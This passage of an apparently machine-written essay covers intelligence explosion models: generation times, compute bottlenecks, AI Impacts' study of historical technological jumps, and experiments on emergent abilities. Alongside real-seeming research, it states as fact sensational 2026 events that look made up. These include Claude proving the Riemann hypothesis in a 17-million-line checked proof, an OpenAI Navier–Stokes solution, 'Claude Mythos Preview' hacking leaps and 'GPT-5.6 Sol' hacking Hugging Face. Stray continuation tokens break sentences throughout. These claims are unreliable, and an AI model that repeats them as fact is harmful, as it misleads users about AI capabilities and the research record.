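In Jones's equation, progress is continuous, and every tiny gain speeds up research at once. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can do any research. Ord compares this with a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel between them, so the howl grows in steps. At a distance of 30 meters, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is too short to notice, but the steps in AI research may last months.

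Whether A can reach infinity in finite time depends on the generation time, which is the length of one round. Suppose each round adds A² to A. In the continuous version of this rule, A reaches infinity in finite time. In rounds, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it is always finite. If a round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so A cannot reach infinity by any date.

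Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time, exactly when two conditions both hold. The generation times must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date, and the gains in A must add up without limit. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, growth is never singular, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely any shorter, growth is singular even if that round adds only 1/*n* to A, though it would take about a century to get there. Whether growth is singular therefore depends mostly on how quickly the rounds shrink, and hardly at all on the size of each gain.

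In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, modeled how rounds of improvement might get shorter if AI took over the work of making computers faster. In his model, if the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which has not been true of chips.

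Doubling time, which forecasters usually quote, can hide whether growth is speeding up because rounds are getting shorter or because each round brings larger gains. A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gains per round keep growing while each round takes three months, the doubling time falls towards zero even though singular growth is impossible. An accelerating trend is not a sign of singular growth either. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would stay finite forever if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

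Li and colleagues reach a matching result in a different model. They assume that better software enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, while ideas become harder to find as soon as the software improves. Any fixed delay, however short, then prevents A from reaching infinity, whatever the value of r. Growth is still very fast. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement in software would become ten-thousandfold after one such period and a hundred-millionfold after two. The proof requires all of the improved labor to arrive after the delay, so it does not cover an AI that also benefits from some improvements immediately, for example by rewriting the tools it works with.

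### What happens when rounds cannot get any shorter

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Some loops might take seconds, such as an AI improving the program that feeds it instructions and tools. But that program is a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out unless the underlying model improved too. Better training methods take months to produce results, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can last three months or more. Companies could partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by shortening the runs with more efficient methods, but nobody knows how much either would help.

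A floor on generation time prevents software from becoming infinitely better in a finite time. For example, if the first generation takes six months, each generation improves software by 50%, and each takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many generations fit into 60 months. If every generation must take at least a month, generations stop getting shorter after 50 months, when software is about 1,000 times better than at the start. Software then improves about 130-fold every year, reaching about 57,000 times its starting level by month 60.

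If each round keeps improving A by the same proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases, numbered from zero:

0. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential in this phase.
2. The rounds are as short as they can be. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
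3. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

AI that improves AI could continue until it is as capable as any mind can be, but growth might stall far below that because of limits in the chips, the type of neural network, the training data or the AI that started the process. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability.

The argument against singular growth is mathematically convincing and rules out the most extreme forecasts, but it is only slightly reassuring because most of an explosion's effects can occur in phases 1 and 2. Ord makes the same point with an even milder case. If AI sped up research tenfold and the speedup then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

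### Bottlenecks

Everything so far assumes that more labor always means more progress. But researchers also need to run experiments, which use computing power, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed. A thousand times as much research labor may therefore not produce a thousand times as much progress.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per worker, σ is 2. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so careful thinking can largely replace experiments, and complements when σ is below 1, so each is of little use without the other.

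Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build σ into the growth model. If labor and computing power start with equal weight in their formula and only the labor grows, research effort rises by these factors:

| AI labor grows by a factor of | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

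When σ is 0.5, nearly all the benefit of extra labor comes from the first tenfold increase, whereas when σ is 2, adding more labor always helps.

The threshold for an explosion depends on σ. When σ is above 1, the threshold is still λ/β = 1. When σ equals 1, λ/β must exceed 1 divided by labor's weight, which is 2 when the weights are equal, so the worked example with r = 1.39 would slow down. (Forethought assumes σ = 1 and multiplies r by labor's weight, so acceleration in its figures still begins at 1.) When σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

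Complementary inputs rule out endless acceleration but still allow a large speedup. The limit of 2 in the table assumes that computing power has half the weight. If its weight were 1%, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be 100. People who are sure that experiments will be a bottleneck therefore still have to say when the bottleneck would start to limit progress.

Researchers also disagree about which input is scarce. If it is raw computing power, better software can reduce the amount each experiment needs. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. In that case, which Whitfill and Wu also model, better software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth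 of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, but this one-time gain would not change the threshold. To keep loosening the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

Besides the shortage of computing power for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two others that could weaken the loop: too little computing power for training, and too few people for the parts of research that AI cannot do. Thorstad's arithmetic concerns the shortage of people. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, to science as a whole.

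Duraisamy admits that this treats the bottlenecks as fixed. In AI research the automated share is growing, so the outcome depends on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks faster than they come to dominate the work. This is the capability half of the double condition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth equation) finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

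Even with unlimited chips and full automation, research might not divide neatly among millions of workers. In Jones's equation, when λ is below 1, each additional researcher adds less than the last but still adds something. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. But if each step needs the result of the one before, adding researchers eventually stops helping. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats the limit on parallel work as another parameter, alongside the difficulty of finding ideas, and argues that it could delay an explosion.

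### Efficiency and intelligence

Most of these models describe a growing number of equally able AI researchers. Real progress also makes each researcher more capable, and it is unclear how to count that gain. Chan and colleagues assume that when better training methods produce a more capable system, research labor grows in proportion to training efficiency, though they call this assumption potentially questionable.

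The threshold for an explosion depends on how quickly research labor grows with A. Suppose labor grows as A to the power *k*, where the usual assumption is *k* = 1. Progress then accelerates if the returns ratio, λ/β, is above 1/*k*. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, *k* could be greater than 1. At *k* = 1.5, an explosion needs a returns ratio of only 0.67. If greater training efficiency brings diminishing gains in research ability, *k* could be 0.7, which raises the threshold to 1.43, and the worked example would no longer produce an explosion. Nobody has measured *k*, and doing so would require a scale of intelligence, which the models were meant to avoid.

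Changing the scale used to measure progress alters some conclusions about growth, but not all. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured by Elo rating, the standard score for chess players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, so their odds of winning have grown exponentially. Ord shows that the choice of scale can affect whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it is singular (reaches infinity in a finite time), because the logarithm of a quantity reaches infinity exactly when the quantity does.

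A measure can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Engineers often record the average time a machine runs between failures, and this becomes infinite even if the machine has only reached 100% accuracy at a certain kind of task. Similarly, unlimited efficiency might leave AI poor at work where the answers are hard to check, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. An efficiency explosion could therefore produce AI that is superhuman in mathematics and programming but not in everything else.

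### Small differences and large outcomes

The models are most useful for identifying what to measure: the returns ratio, the generation time, the elasticity of substitution, the share of research that AI can do, the speedup when it takes over, and the distance to the ceiling. They also show how much small errors can change the result. With the starting growth rate and β of the worked example, a returns ratio of 1.2 leads to infinity in under three years, a ratio of 1.05 does so in almost eleven, and a ratio of 0.95 never does. Measurements of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05, and Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth will reach infinity, because returns might rise or fall later.

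This extreme sensitivity appears only much later in the curve. After one year, software has improved 7.0-fold at a ratio of 1.05 and 5.9-fold at 0.95, a gap unlikely to separate a safe outcome from a catastrophic one. For governments planning a year or two ahead, the size of the initial speedup may matter as much as whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.

People can also influence the outcome. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves part of its AI workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. Permanently moving half of the workforce only delays the explosion, from about 17 months to 44 in their worked example. But if the share moved grows with capability, reaching 47% when software is ten times better and 85% when it is a thousand times better, growth becomes exponential instead of explosive. The safety work may still fall behind. In another of their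 examples, the gap keeps growing even though capability never explodes and almost the whole workforce ends up on safety.

These models describe a software intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up, rather than a jump off the trend. In the continuous models, capability passes through every intermediate level as it rises, and Forethought states that its analysis does not depend on any discontinuous jump. The distinction is slightly less clear in models where progress comes in rounds, because if the rounds stay long while the gains per round grow, one late round could equal years of earlier progress. Even then, researchers inside the company would have seen progress accelerating for some time before that round.

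A jump without such a build-up would require an unusually large discovery, and growth models cannot estimate how common those are. Forethought assumes smooth trends and acknowledges that this may understate the chance of very fast and very slow outcomes. Li and colleagues instead model progress as arriving in random lumps, but they have to choose the size of a lump themselves because no data on AI research measure it directly. The record of other technologies is the obvious place to look for such data.

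## What the history of technology shows about sudden jumps

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and three colleagues searched history for advances that put some measure of technology many years ahead of its trend. They kept adding cases until 2020 and ended with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Their count is an obvious source for a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar past cases.

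### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a cash bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They needed a measure with usable historical data for each technology, which was often hard to find. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The researchers also had a fair amount of choice in what to measure. Someone studying cotton gins, for example, could track the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injured workers.

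AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. At each new data point, a researcher decides what the trend had been until then, treating it as a straight line or an exponential unless it is very clearly something else. The researcher converts the gain into years of progress at the old rate, then subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

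AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the jump was a real departure from it. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

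| Date | Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
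| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps concern speed across the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than it looks. The data also contain errors. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected that more work might change one or two entries, but would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three.

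### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Before nuclear weapons, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength, or about 500 years per doubling. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for its weight. Going from twice to 4,500 times the strength of TNT requires 11.1 doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old pace.

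AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if early gunpowder is left out. A straight line through the round numbers above would give about three million years. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but it is large under any reasonable trend.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggested a physical reason. Atomic nuclei store roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical bonds, with a gap of about a thousandfold between the strongest chemical store and the weakest nuclear one. Engineers therefore had no intermediate explosive to build first.

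The jump to nuclear weapons does not show up as a sudden fall in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, while each additional bomb of Fat Man's type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the average to about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

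AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds no sudden fall in the US syphilis death rate equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier pace, although the disease became far less deadly at about the time penicillin arrived. The largest departure from the trend was worth about five years and came around 1940, before the drug was widely available. In June 1942 the country still had only enough American-made penicillin for ten patients.

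The older syphilis treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. However, it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. This was a huge improvement, but so was the replacement of mercury by the arsenic drug Salvarsan in 1910, so progress was already fast. AI Impacts could not measure the full burden of treatment precisely enough to rule out a jump there. Judging by the death rate, at least, a famous breakthrough can transform a field without moving it far from its trend.

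### Grace's conclusion

In a 2018 review for AI Impacts, Grace weighed each argument for a large jump in AI against the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". She found none of them convincing but left the question open.

One of these arguments is that developers could run a huge number of copies as soon as they had one human-level AI. Grace replies that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

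Another argument is that a small technical gain might cross a threshold and suddenly become very valuable. Grace answers with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, yet they changed warfare enormously without being obviously cheaper per ton of explosive, so the pattern is not much reassurance.

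Grace also discounted the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, because feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. That objection is weaker now, because Grace said the feedback argument could become strong if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth, and estimates by Chan and colleagues suggest such growth, though with large uncertainties. But such growth would usually be a fast continuous takeoff rather than a jump.

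"Extremely low" also needs a number. When the review first appeared, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. In April 2020, after the larger count, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than previously thought, though "still not that common".

### How low is the base rate?

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 12 in 38, or 32%, probably overstates the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds "big" jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies in a different sample. Its author guesses that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. He or she thinks even this may be too high.

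An overestimate doesn't weaken the argument that a jump in AI is unlikely, because the true rate is even lower. But the rate among technologies that people suspected might jump may be a better guide to AI than the rate among technologies picked at random, because AI would certainly have been one of the suspected cases. AI Impacts also studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside those periods.

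Deciding what to count is a bigger difficulty. AI Impacts found that trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps per year and that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The estimated chance of at least one jump depends heavily on which figure is used.

| Comparison | Calculation | Chance of a large, robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| A trend during ten years | 1 − 0.999^10 | 1% |
| A technology in the sample of 50 | 4 ÷ 50 | 8% |
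| A trend in the AI Impacts study | 12 ÷ 38 | 32% |
| A trend during thirty new data points | 1 − 0.986^30 | 34% |

If AI developers set ten new records a year, they will produce thirty data points in three years, whereas builders of tall structures once took centuries to produce a few. The yearly rate seems too low for a field that moves this fast. The rate per data point is probably too high, since records set a month apart are unlikely to be separated by a hundred years of progress. We can't determine from the historical record alone where between 1% and 34% the right figure lies.

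### The choice of measure

AI Impacts found that the 16 trends tracking a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump.

This is mildly reassuring about AI, because developers and customers care about general usefulness, which is closer to a product's main job than to a single feature. A feature can jump just because somebody decides to pay for it. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent shells about 25 miles up, compared with about one mile for the previous record. Its shells carried a small payload and it was too inaccurate for targets smaller than a city, so armies may have been able to build such a gun earlier but not thought it worthwhile. However, six trends are not many, and a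 jump in one narrow ability can matter a great deal if the ability is designing weapons or doing AI research.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not keep following the hyperbola, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial disappointment and never filled its cargo holds.

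People who track the right trend can see some jumps coming. Aircraft got steadily faster after 1903, but for years none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record at once. Similarly, AI might improve gradually at several parts of a job but show up in the statistics only when it can do the whole job. Forecasters who tracked its progress on each part would have some warning.

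A jump may be a warning of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, progress is unlikely to return to its old pace after a jump.

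### Ordinary technology or a rare transition

Some people reject the comparison with ships and bridges. They argue that machines that can replace human thought should instead be compared with the few events that changed what life on Earth could do, such as the origin of humans, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

Three transitions are too few for a reliable base rate. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a handful of cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If none of the three transitions was a jump, the estimate for the next one is 20%. If only the origin of humans was a jump, it is 40%, and if all three were, it is 80%. Reclassifying one transition therefore changes the estimate by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 for reclassifying one trend in the larger AI Impacts sample.

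The origin of humans and the Industrial Revolution are hard to classify as sudden or gradual. The first took many generations, and the second took decades. Both look more like changes in the rate of growth than single steps, so even someone who accepts the comparison with AI might count neither as a jump.

AI Impacts also doubts that overtaking humans is a special moment for a technology. People vary widely in skill, and a machine may be better than people at one task and worse at another, so it overtakes them gradually. This argument seems right while AI assists people, but it is less convincing once AI can do all of AI research, because the number of researchers could then rise very quickly from thousands to millions. The Manhattan Project brought a sudden surge of effort to explosives, and automated research could bring a much larger one to AI.

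There is a good argument for giving ordinary technologies more weight than the rare transitions. Whether a technology jumps should depend mainly on how people develop it, and engineers develop AI much as they develop other products, by testing many versions and keeping the best. The importance of the result is little reason to expect a jump, though it is a reason to worry about one. Still, giving the rare transitions no weight would be overconfident, since no earlier product could take over its designers' work.

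### Claude Mythos and the trend in hacking

The historical study included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won a 2012 contest with an error rate of 16.4%, when no earlier entrant had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on how one scales the error rate. The contest had run for only two years before that, so the trend is based on very little data.

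In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and extended the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

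Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. The software tool curl had already been heavily audited and checked with earlier AI tools when its maintainers used Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

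*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a different measure, the length of hacking task that AI completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above that faster trend too. A model that tripled the length would be about 13 months ahead of the slower trend but only 7 months ahead of the faster one. The institute could not measure the new models precisely, because Mythos Preview completed the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt.

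Observers also disagree about which trend to use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, mentions an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend across all companies, because Claude went from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions whether the analysis means much. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes frontier capabilities as still on trend.

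Seven months is far less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. But a threshold measured in years is very hard to meet in a field that moves so fast. Nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful per kilogram as the explosives before them. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete rose 2,250-fold overnight, that would be 11.1 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, this equals about four years and four months of progress, which is too little to count as substantial by AI Impacts' standard. A ten-year jump would require an increase of about 48-million-fold.

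The historical base rate for hundred-year jumps is therefore little help in estimating how often jumps of one to five years occur, though these are probably more common and could be dangerous in AI. AI Impacts did not systematically count jumps that small, and Grace lists the distribution of smaller jumps as an open question.

The Mythos result may also be the start of faster growth rather than a one-time jump. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, the later GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend. If growth has sped up, that would match the pattern in which jumps and changes in growth rate happen together.

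### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI's recent successes in mathematics look even more sudden. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

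Expressing this as a jump in years would require an earlier trend. For decades AI had solved no famous problems, so this is one of the starts from zero that AI Impacts handles separately. A problem's age is a poor substitute, because a problem can stay open for a century through neglect as well as difficulty. A better measure would start with a long list of open problems that mathematicians had ranked by difficulty before AI solved any of them. Analysts could then check whether AI had moved gradually from easier problems to harder ones or skipped most of the list. They would also have to separate the effect of better AI from that of greater spending, as with the search for software flaws.

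A proof is also either complete or not, and this all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt. Like the early aircraft, AI may have improved for years before it could solve a famous problem in mathematics. It might then solve several within months of one another even if its underlying ability never jumped. A real jump in ability could produce the same run of proofs, so although the proofs are strong evidence of how capable AI has become, they are only weak evidence about whether it improved suddenly.

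## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly

AI training can be repeated, unlike the history of ships or explosives. Researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes, or hundreds of times at one size, and test each one. Since 2022 they have used such experiments to find out whether particular abilities appear gradually or suddenly.

### Smooth loss, abrupt scores

In a scaling experiment, researchers train a series of models that differ mainly in size or in the computing power used for training. They measure each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in a text. They also measure its scores on particular tasks, such as the percentage of arithmetic problems it gets right.

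Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some task scores stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples from several families of models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), when they did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM did better than guessing at 540 billion.

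If skill at AI research behaved like this, one more increase in model size could produce it with little warning, even if the loss curve were smooth.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A model adding two four-digit numbers usually got credit only if the whole answer was right. When Schaeffer's team instead counted how much of GPT-3's answer was wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, they found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The team could also make abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition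 networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 steps |

The middle column is the accuracy raised to the 50th power. When accuracy rises by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of success on the whole task rises from about 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 2.

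The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never repairs one. If an AI with an accuracy of 0.90 learned to catch and fix four-fifths of its mistakes, 2% of its steps would end up wrong, and its success rate on the 50-step task would rise from 0.5% to 36%. Its scores on other long tasks would rise too, so one modest improvement could look like a jump in many abilities at once.

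People who take emergence seriously can reasonably reply to Schaeffer that a measure that jumps abruptly is the right one when the consequences depend on finishing the whole task. A burglar who gets through 49 of a bank's 50 locks takes home nothing. Similarly, an AI that can do most, but not all, of the steps from a research idea to a working model may produce nothing useful.

Schaeffer's result is more useful as a source of warning, because someone who tracks accuracy per step can predict the surge, but only with precise measurements. A forecaster who expects the next model to reach 0.97 accuracy per step will predict a 22% success rate on the 50-step task. If the model reaches 0.99, the rate will be 61%. For most real projects, nobody knows the accuracy per step that precisely, or even how many steps there are.

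### Training the same model hundreds of times

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover 8% of the most abrupt BIG-Bench tasks, and investigates whether luck plays a part. Training starts with random values for a model's parameters and presents the data in random order. Most scaling experiments involve only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of luck.

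The team trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, depending on whether the model had found a general method. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden improvement and concluded that the ability requires a particular size.

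There was also a real threshold, at a much smaller size than the one at which most models succeeded. Highly successful models first appeared when the network had three layers instead of two. The two clusters remained when the team replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so the scoring rule had not created them.

Repeating this with large models would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and randomly reset its final layers 80 times. They then retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid answer. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy reached roughly the guessing level or better. A version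 of Qwen with three times as many parameters reached that level consistently with only 10%. The copies had mostly learned to answer in the right format, which is very different from being able to do research.

A company that trains one leading model a year sees only one of these random outcomes each year. If the chance of learning a crucial skill rises from 20% to 60% between two models, the first may lack the skill entirely and the second may have it in full. But luck averages out over many independent skills. With a thousand such skills, the first model would learn about 200 and the second about 600, give or take a few dozen. A sudden jump in general ability therefore requires many abilities to depend on the same missing skill, or to arrive together for some other reason.

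### Abilities that appear partway through training

An ability can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. In the run they plotted in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied randomly from run to run, but larger models acquired the ability earlier on average. Every run at the two largest sizes acquired it by the end of training, while some of the smaller models never did.

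The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. Attention had been spread almost evenly over the sequence, but after the leap, parts of the network concentrated on the previous item and on whatever had followed it the first time. When the researchers transplanted these attention patterns into the copy saved just before the leap, that copy gained most of the missing ability. This is a small, real example of the "missing gear" from the theories of intelligence, where most of a mechanism is in place but does little until the last part is added.

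A simpler experiment suggests why the last part can arrive abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 16 ones and zeros. To predict each digit of the output, the network had to find the right three digits of the input and work out whether they contained an odd number of ones. Finding only two of the three did not improve its predictions. Progress stalled for long periods, then jumped each time the network found another set of three. When the researchers directed its attention to the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

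Pythia's training run lasted 143,000 steps, and for most of it the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so each leap takes less than 1% of the run. In a three-month training run for a leading model, 1% is less than a day. Nobody has shown that important abilities arrive this quickly in leading models, but if they did, engineers who tested only once a week could miss the leap.

Small networks can also generalize suddenly long after they seem to have finished learning, which researchers call grokking. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, a network memorized the answers to a set of arithmetic problems within about a thousand steps, but took nearly a million to solve similar problems it had not seen. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network of this kind and found that a general method had been forming gradually while the memorized answers masked it. The leap was therefore visible in advance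 on the right internal measure, but the researchers had to work out the network's finished method before they knew what to measure. This approach would be little help with an ability that nobody has seen yet.

### The same history on different scales

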